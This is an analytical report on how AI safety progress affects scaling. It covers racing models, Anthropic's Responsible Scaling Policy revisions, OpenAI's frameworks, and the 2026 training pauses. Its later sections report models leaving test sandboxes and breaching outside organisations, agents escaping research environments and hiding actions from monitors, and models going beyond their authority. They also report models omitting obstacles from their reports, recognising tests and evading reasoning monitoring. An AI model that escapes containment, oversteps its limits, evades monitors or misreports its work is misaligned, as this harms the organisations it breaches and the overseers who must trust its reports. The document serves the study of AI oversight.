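Safety progress can also make developers more willing to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that face a disaster only when the leader's capability is above a safety threshold, which rises over time. Faster safety progress makes it easier for the firms to advance only as fast as the threshold rises, probably because they lose less profit by waiting when it rises faster. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms cannot see clearly whether the others have stopped, each holds out, waiting for the others to stop first.

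Gan's model contains an extreme version of this effect. If companies learned nothing from safety research, a delay would only expose the world to danger for longer, so companies would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. Better safety research therefore makes each month of waiting more useful, but it also makes the current pace less dangerous, which weakens the case for waiting. Models can differ on whether better safety research encourages racing because they give these two effects different weights.

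*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models limits on scaling rather than safety techniques. In the model, people learn about a technology by scaling it up, which may be irreversible, and by waiting, which postpones the benefits. The firm cares too little about harm to others or gains more than its share from success. The paper recommends an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may scale in each period and changes as evidence arrives. Of the rules considered, it gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator knows little about the firm's aims or private information. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would never later want to replace.

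A cap is enough because the firm is more eager to scale than society is. If the firm still chooses to stay below the cap, that choice probably serves society too, so the regulator has no reason to require the firm to scale up to it.

The model can also include safety research that could make a dangerous technology safe but is less likely to succeed the further the technology has scaled. For example, if researchers have a 10% chance of success each year while the technology is small and 5% once it is large, their chance of succeeding within three years is 27% if it stays small and 14% if it is already large. Limiting scaling therefore increases safety, and as safety improves, the regulator can raise the limit. The model is built so that safety improvements allow more scaling, but the regulator, who counts the harm to everyone, decides how much.

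The model has one firm and assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. In June 2026, they judged that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause now looked premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. The point about learning from scaling is fair, but a risk that did not lead to disaster may still have been serious.

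The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, made a broader case for restraint in 2026. He argued that safety progress takes time, so if humanity needs more of it than a race allows, refusing to slow down amounts to planning to die. He also doubts that the incentives to race are as bad as people often assume. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

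Each side has good reason to rush if its rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, which may well outweigh the advantage of winning. Racing and mutual restraint can therefore both be stable. Each side's choice depends on what it expects from the other, so a government that assumes its rival will race may cause the race. The argument fails if one side does not believe in the danger, because that side will rush whatever the other does.

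Carlsmith also estimates how much another year of delay must lower the risk from misaligned AI to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, he estimates that a reduction of between 0.1 and 1 percentage point would be enough, depending on whether future generations or people alive today count for more. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for at least a few years. Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, counted only people alive today and concluded that a delay of at most a few years is usually justified.

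Because the answer depends on how fast the risk is falling, Carlsmith prefers standards that apply at each new level of capability, with a realistic way to meet them, over a single long pause. He worries that international limits could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. He also rejects the view that safety advocates should largely give up technical research and campaign only for restraint, because a delay is worth little if nobody uses it to make AI safer.

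### What researchers would have to measure

To apply these models to real companies, researchers would need at least six quantities:

| Quantity | What depends on it | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How far developers hold back because of danger | Whether a safety technique has any restraint to remove | Finished models that companies withhold, with dates and reasons |
| How well a technique works at higher capability | Whether it rewards building a stronger system | Tests of one safeguard on several generations of models |
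| The share of the harm that a developer would bear | The width of the dangerous valley | Liability rules and insurance contracts |
| The value of a head start | How much safety rivals give up for speed | Sales and prices after early and late releases |
| The risk that a month of delay removes | Whether a limit is worth its cost | How quickly researchers fix known weaknesses |
| The gap between believed and real protection | Whether developers go further than they intend | Companies' risk estimates compared with later breaches |

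The hardest quantity to estimate is the risk that would have remained if the developer had not responded. Researchers could compare AI companies that adopt the same safeguard at different times, as economists did with states and seat-belt laws. But there are few such companies, and they react to each other's releases, so none is a reliable control for the others. Researchers also cannot count existential catastrophes, so any estimate would have to rely on smaller and more frequent harms, such as successful misuse, and developers may respond differently to those.

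## Company policies that tied scaling to safeguards, 2023 to mid-2026

In March 2023, just over a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted developers to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts could check, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No leading company agreed to pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

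Six months later, on September 19, 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which required stricter safeguards as models became more capable, in steps called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic modelled these levels loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms, so the policy borrowed the principle of matching containment to risk, which gene researchers had adopted at Asilomar. Anthropic's models were at ASL-2 at the time. The company could keep scaling, but it would have to pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. The letter's signatories had wanted companies to stop first and work out the rules during the pause.

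### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky helped to develop if-then commitments in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. In the Carnegie Endowment primer he explains them with one example, an AI model that could act as an expert adviser to someone making a chemical or biological weapon. The commitment sets a tripwire at the point where the model's advice would give a malicious user a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer whose model reaches the tripwire must meet two conditions:

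- It may offer the model only in forms from which a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice.
- It may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned.

The developer needs to store the model securely as well as train it to refuse dangerous requests, because anyone who has the weights can undo that training. The storage condition can also stop development, since nobody can train a model without storing it. A developer with poor security would have to pause once its models showed signs of approaching the tripwire. Under OpenAI's early framework, the company could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower.

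The same commitment can delay a model for a long time or not at all. In this invented example, a model reaches the tripwire in month 10:

| When the safeguards are ready | What the company does | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Month 8 | Releases the model on time | None |
| Month 14 | Waits for the safeguards | 4 months |
| Month 14 | Loosens the commitment in month 11 and releases the model | 1 month |
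| Nobody knows | Pauses until it has them or changes its policy | Open-ended |

In the first row, an outsider cannot tell whether the commitment made the company finish its safeguards sooner or made no difference.

Supporters saw these policies as a way to pause scaling under certain conditions. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued in the essay *RSPs are pauses done right* that a workable pause needs a stated condition for starting again, and that a responsible scaling policy (RSP) supplies one. The campaign group ControlAI criticised the policies that autumn, arguing that "responsible scaling" let companies keep building more powerful systems while appearing to accept limits. Simeon Campos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, objected that the policies lacked the clear limits on acceptable risk that other dangerous industries set.

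Supporters and critics compared the policies with different alternatives. If a company would otherwise scale without any rule, a responsible scaling policy (RSP) can only slow it down. But if companies or governments would otherwise have agreed to stop, an RSP lets scaling continue. In 2023 no leading company had agreed to stop, so the critics' reading depends mostly on the claim that the policies weakened pressure to limit scaling and so helped prevent a pause that might otherwise have come later.

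The primer on if-then commitments describes a search for ways to prepare for AI's risks without slowing new technology unnecessarily, and Karnofsky never presented the commitments as a way to stop AI. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that mature risk management could take decades, so companies should adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. Commitments that can be revised are easier to adopt, but a company can also revise them just when they start to constrain it.

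### Claude Opus 4 and the first serious test

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found some small lapses, according to its revision log (Anthropic, 2026). Staff had finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. They also could not confidently show the margin of safety that the policy required for further scaling. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking. Version 2.0 doubled the maximum interval between full assessments to six months and replaced fixed tests with an overall case that a model was far enough from the threshold. Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes and split the AI research threshold in two.

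On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It had not established that the model crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but it could not rule this out, so it activated the safeguards as a precaution. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in internal tests, Opus 4 advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models had.

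The safeguards had a fairly narrow purpose. In deployment, they were mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's plan from October 2024 had four layers: checks on who may use the model with fewer restrictions, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a procedure for fixing jailbreaks. The security measures protected the model weights, for example by giving staff only temporary access that someone else had to approve. Protection against theft by states was left to the next level of safeguards.

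Anthropic later said that ASL-3 came at a reasonable cost. The nearest public figures come from tests of similar classifiers, which Anthropic published in early 2025. Those classifiers increased the computing power needed to run a model by about 24%. They also raised the share of ordinary requests that it refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in every 260 requests. In an automated test with 10,000 attempted jailbreaks, 86% succeeded against an unprotected model and 4.4% against a protected one. When Anthropic invited the public to try, one participant found a universal jailbreak. Such tests measure how hard a safeguard is to break. It is harder to establish how much the safeguard lowers the chance of a real-world attack.

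Two changes to Anthropic's policy had made it easier to comply with. On May 14, 2025, eight days before Opus 4's release, version 2.2 excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The company had also dropped a 2023 promise to define ASL-4, including its warning tests, by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. By May 2025 the policy contained broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests. Under the original promise, Anthropic might have had to delay Opus 4 until it had written them.

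The release of Opus 4 fits both readings of the RSP. Anthropic credits the policy with making it develop better classifiers, and those classifiers let it release a model that the policy would otherwise have stopped. But there is no public evidence that work on the classifiers delayed Opus 4, or that Anthropic would have withheld the model without an RSP.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and treated its biological capability as "high" without definitive evidence that it could help a novice. It did the same in August with GPT-5's reasoning model, and it released both with extra safeguards. In April, OpenAI had revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

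Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and said it had sped up its work on safeguards. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argued that such thresholds were among the few mechanisms that might lead a company to withhold a model. In these cases, though, companies that came near a threshold added safeguards and released the model anyway.

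### Why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment

Version 3.0 of the RSP took effect on February 24, 2026, and no longer committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not keep risks acceptable. In 29 months, the commitment had not led to any publicly known pause. Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because it is hard to know when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

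Another reason was that the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, when Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. The third reason was that no company could build some of the later safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND judges that SL5, a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

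All three reasons involve competition. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it dropped its commitment to pause before it had needed to act on it.

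The old commitment was also weaker than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 still requires delay in some circumstances, mostly involving "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

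| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Whether it must delay |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Protection at least as good as theirs overall | Yes, until it has caught up |
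| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Under Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic doesn't have to delay if a careless rival is close behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* also reports that the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. In models of competition between developers, each firm often wants to stop only if the others do. Version 3.0 turns that preference into policy, so whether Anthropic delays now depends on what its rivals do and on what it can find out about them.

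Anthropic also moved protection against theft by states from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It replaced fixed requirements with promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals, grade its own progress on them, and issue a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one of these goals, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, in October 2026, almost three months early.

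Anthropic dropped one threshold just as its models were approaching it. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but said that ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming increasingly difficult and subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced it with a threshold for models that could sabotage important systems. Anthropic says several earlier models probably meet the new threshold, but the policy requires the company only to describe those models' behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk. Anthropic had already published a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, which was some of the work the old threshold would have required.

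Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks now that the pause commitment is gone. Breaking the commitment would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding anything in return, and noted that Anthropic still largely judges itself. They added that if only regulation can solve the problem of competition, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

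Williams and Freund viewed the new policy more favorably after reading it more closely. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and they had already doubted that it would ever pause. If Anthropic had kept the commitment, it would have had to either pause and fall behind or use the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down how much risk its models added. The old policy had a similar flaw, since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund preferred that the company state honestly what it would do. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also welcomed the honesty, but argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on and so made future agreements between companies harder.

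Anthropic revised the policy three more times that spring. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to account, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, on May 26, Anthropic changed its threshold for help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It had acknowledged in April that, read very literally, the existing wording already covered Claude Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made expert teams more productive. The company said, plausibly, that this reading did not match the danger it had in mind. But a developer that writes its own thresholds can reword them when a model reaches them.

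### Models for vetted users only

Six weeks after dropping the pause commitment, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the RSP did not require this decision. The policy had no formal category for cyberattacks, and Anthropic judged catastrophic risk to be low in the categories it did have. The clearest case of a company holding back a model in this period therefore came from a judgement about a specific danger rather than an if-then commitment. Axios reports that in later testing, Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

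Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of the model since February 24, the day version 3.0 took effect. Before allowing widespread internal use, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its systems, the first time it had set aside such a period. The check delayed widespread internal use by a day, while most customers waited nine weeks after the April announcement for a comparable model.

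OpenAI used vetting mainly to give some people extra capabilities, whereas Anthropic at first used it to withhold an entire model from everyone who had not been vetted. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the company would extend its vetting programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, starting with a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive about security work. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month. Two weeks afterwards, it began a limited preview of a cybersecurity version, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

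When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it too separated the two groups. Claude Mythos 5, the version for vetted cyberdefenders, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but lacks some of its filters. At first, Fable 5's filters diverted requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic deliberately made them broad enough to block almost all biology questions, including harmless ones about symptoms and laboratory results, because it could not yet reliably distinguish these from dangerous research.

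Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". In August a retrained filter cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. Anthropic's account is the most direct evidence in this period for the claim that safeguards let scaling continue, because it describes both what the company did and what it would have done without the broad filter. However, the delay is the company's own estimate, made after the fact, and the company had a reason to justify a filter that had annoyed customers.

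Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available but still limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. Safeguards let the public use the model for most purposes, but its most dangerous abilities stayed restricted.

The American export controls of June 12 stopped this wider access for reasons outside any company policy. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the order barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the company suspended access for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. A classifier ended the dispute and let Anthropic regain its customers, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often, which made the product slightly worse.

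Anthropic then began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The technique that led to the export controls would probably score low on the first measure, because weaker models could find the same flaws. If officials adopted such a scale, they might react less to minor failures and more firmly to serious ones.

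Anthropic kept building throughout this period. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes an exchange in October 2026 between Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, and Nathan Calvin, a critic of its policies. Amodei listed the delay to Mythos and the aggressive biology filters among Anthropic's sacrifices for safety. Calvin listed version 3.0 of the RSP and deals for $500 billion of computing power. Both lists can be accurate, since Anthropic gave up some sales of one model for a few months, but there is no sign that it bought fewer chips for the next.

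### Effects on demands for stricter limits

Anthropic wanted its thresholds to increase pressure for limits. When a model became dangerous enough to need new safeguards, the company planned to use the evidence to urge governments and rivals to act. It later concluded that this had happened only to a small extent, and blamed the ambiguity of its tests. Anthropic may also have reduced some of the alarm in May 2025 by announcing that Opus 4 might help someone make a biological weapon at the same time as it announced that safeguards were in place.

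Some experts became more worried. Newman and colleagues treated the new safeguards as "an implicit admission that the risks are real" and used them to argue for independent oversight and for the ability to refuse releases. However, they were AI policy researchers who already knew the subject well. Climate researchers similarly found that drastic remedies alarmed some people more than they reassured them.

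The policies may have had more influence on the kind of limit governments considered. Eleven other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and California, New York and the European Union then required frontier developers to have them. Legislators who wanted to regulate AI could now write the companies' approach into law, which is easier than designing a cap on development. In experiments with officials and activists, voluntary programmes reduced demand for strict regulation most when a whole industry took part, and by 2026 most leading AI developers did. This is consistent with the claim that safeguards weaken pressure to limit scaling. But a federal government hostile to regulation might have rejected a cap anyway, and without the companies' example even these laws might have been harder to pass.

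Williams and Freund suggest that a safeguard could reduce pressure to limit scaling by arriving in time to prevent a pause. If a leading company paused, it would give a credible signal that it took the danger seriously, and this might push others to act. Williams and Freund expect a much weaker reaction to a risk report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and carries on. Nobody could test this before mid-2026 because no leading developer had stopped training a model under its policy.

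Dropping the commitment damaged confidence in voluntary promises. In a second post on the policy, thezvi called version 3.0 a plan rather than a set of commitments, and cited Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic does less than it recommends for everyone, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed. If people had been relying on the old promise instead of asking for laws, its removal should have made them ask for laws again. But the critics who objected most had usually wanted stronger limits already, so their anger does not show that anyone else changed their mind.

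## Containment failures and company pauses, July to December 2026

In July 2026, two OpenAI models under test left their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The breach hurt nobody and did little economic damage, as Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their models reached real organisations during tests.

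Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an error had left the tests connected, so the barrier was missing, whereas OpenAI's had failed. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records, and disclosed them on July 30. In August, while preparing records for an outside evaluator, it found the fourth, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

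These failures offer a way to test the claim that containment lets scaling continue. If the claim is right, scaling should slow when containment fails and pick up again after repairs. A failure can slow scaling only once the company notices it, so Anthropic's January incident could not have had this effect before August.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which other work could resume.

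On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Astra's abilities therefore gave OpenAI a reason, separate from the breach, to restrict training.

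OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen and attack its research environments and to monitor more of its models' activity. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and it was using smaller runs to gather evidence that its models were aligned. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said that staff could not resume paused work for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

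If OpenAI's new monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, the company would have to cut that work by about a sixth to run the monitoring. A safety technique can therefore make a developer willing to accept the risk of more scaling, while reducing how much scaling its chips can support.

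On September 20, a different model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI had prepared a safety case for the training run, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk was acceptable. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, which was false, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), the company stopped the run and decided not to resume training that model. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and done more security tests.

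That pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack the research environment, and some escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The statement does not rule out routes that would be harder to exploit.

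The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system. OpenAI told the groups it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

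These two pauses are better evidence for the scaling claim than the delay to Claude Mythos Preview, because OpenAI stopped training as well as holding back a release. It gave risk as the reason, named the safeguards it needed and restarted when it judged them ready. Concern about lawsuits and regulators may also have contributed, since OpenAI's models had just breached another firm. The September repairs took only days, so it is unknown whether OpenAI would have kept training paused if they had taken a year.

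### One model withheld and another released

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and getting it to persist with difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less readily than earlier models. Customers want that persistence, but it can lead a model to take unauthorised actions.

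Associated Press (2026) links the decision to a wider industry effort to slow development until safety measures catch up. OpenAI needed a better-behaved model, because this one's faults would have appeared in customers' own systems and better isolation could not have solved that problem.

OpenAI's next release was GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17. In the results that thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes from the card, the new model did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, released in September. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. It was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

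OpenAI responded with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. After finding that GPT-6.2 Astra resisted jailbreaks less well, it also changed which high-risk requests the model refuses. OpenAI mainly compared the model with GPT-6 Astra, so the headline results do not show how far it had improved on the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. According to thezvi, similar scores suggest that OpenAI is losing ground, because more capable models pose a harder problem and may behave better when they recognise a test.

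### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns patterns from huge amounts of data. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, which will last at least six weeks, and longer if safety progress falls short. According to Scripps News, the company is moving technical staff to safety, security and alignment work and setting up computing systems that better protect its model weights from theft.

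Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses any newly trained frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Safety and security research is exempt. The company is holding back some newer models from general release until its misuse filters improve.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check the delay because they never saw the original start date and will not see pretraining begin. The prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26 for its stock market listing had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to protect the weights. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the earlier disclosure makes it more likely that the delay is real, though a shortage of staff or suitable computers might have held up the run anyway.

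Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors apparently did not consider the loss of six weeks serious, although index funds also had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding the company.

The table compares the four decisions.

| | OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI's September pause | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What stopped** | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and many other research tasks | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Public release | The start of pretraining for the next model |
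| **For how long** | Two weeks, with the largest run still on hold on August 18 | 11 days | No release. GPT-6.2 Astra followed 50 days later | At least six weeks |
| **What the company had to show** | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence of alignment | That it had closed the gap, with further security tests | That the model stays within its authority and reports its work properly | Enough progress on security and alignment |
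| **Who judged** | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| **What continued** | Smaller training runs, and safety work first among the paused tasks | Security tests, and customers' use of released models | Use of GPT-6 Astra, and frontier training from October 1 | Sales, safety work and research with existing models |

In every case, the company that wanted to proceed also decided when it was safe to do so. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. The scientists at Asilomar had likewise judged the containment for their own experiments.

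Both companies have begun to let outsiders examine them more closely. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its safeguards from inside the company. Six people from Apollo will spend four months there studying whether training has encouraged models to work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. OpenAI will still decide whether to resume training, though the assessors can inform that decision.

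### How long the delays were

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 on November 9, or about one release every 11 weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, and the one for GPT-6.2 Astra were also about 11 weeks apart, but that period includes the September pause and the withheld model. Anthropic's figure is therefore the better measure of the normal time between releases.

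| Delay | Length | Share of an 11-week gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | 14 days | 18% |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 14% |
| From withholding GPT-6.1 Astra to releasing GPT-6.2 Astra | 50 days | 65% |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 42 days | 55% |

The third figure overstates how long customers waited. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers got a new model 17 to 47 days later than planned.

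Anthropic's delay is harder to compare, because a company can build several releases on one pretraining run. Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial, since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be about half of it. The public had already waited about 15 weeks for a model comparable to the early Claude Mythos that Anthropic's staff were using. That wait was longer than any delay in the autumn, but it delayed only the release.

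Faster progress also means that a delay of the same length holds back more of it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi describes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, six weeks without any progress would lose as much as 12 weeks did before. But the other 46 weeks of the year would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks did at the earlier pace. The actual loss is smaller than in this example because delaying one pretraining run does not stop Anthropic from improving the models it already has.

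The pauses slowed some of the work that makes models more capable, but they were short compared with the release cycle and the recent acceleration. They support the claim that a containment failure can interrupt scaling, but they do not show that risk has become the main limit on its pace.

### Isolation in training, alignment after release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, describes four layers of protection that the company combines differently as a model moves from research to internal use and then public use. A safety review comes before each new stage.

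During training, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring, because it does not yet know how well the model will behave. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. Sandboxes limit what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and further barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Other models keep attacking these barriers to find weaknesses. If staff decide to intervene, a "Control Room" system can stop a research run's output within 35 seconds, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

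Isolation is too restrictive once a model is in use, because employees want it to read their messages, search the web and change code, and customers want it to work on their own computers. OpenAI therefore relies more on alignment and on system-level controls, which restrict what a model can do if it attempts something harmful. It still monitors models in most settings, including every internal use that involves tools.

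The shift from containment to alignment explains why OpenAI could end a training pause in 11 days but did not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Engineers can repair a network and test the repair, but they have no equally direct way to confirm that a model will respect its limits in situations the tests did not cover. Containment can let a developer continue training, but the model's alignment has to be good enough before the developer can safely release it. The two techniques may therefore allow different parts of scaling to continue.

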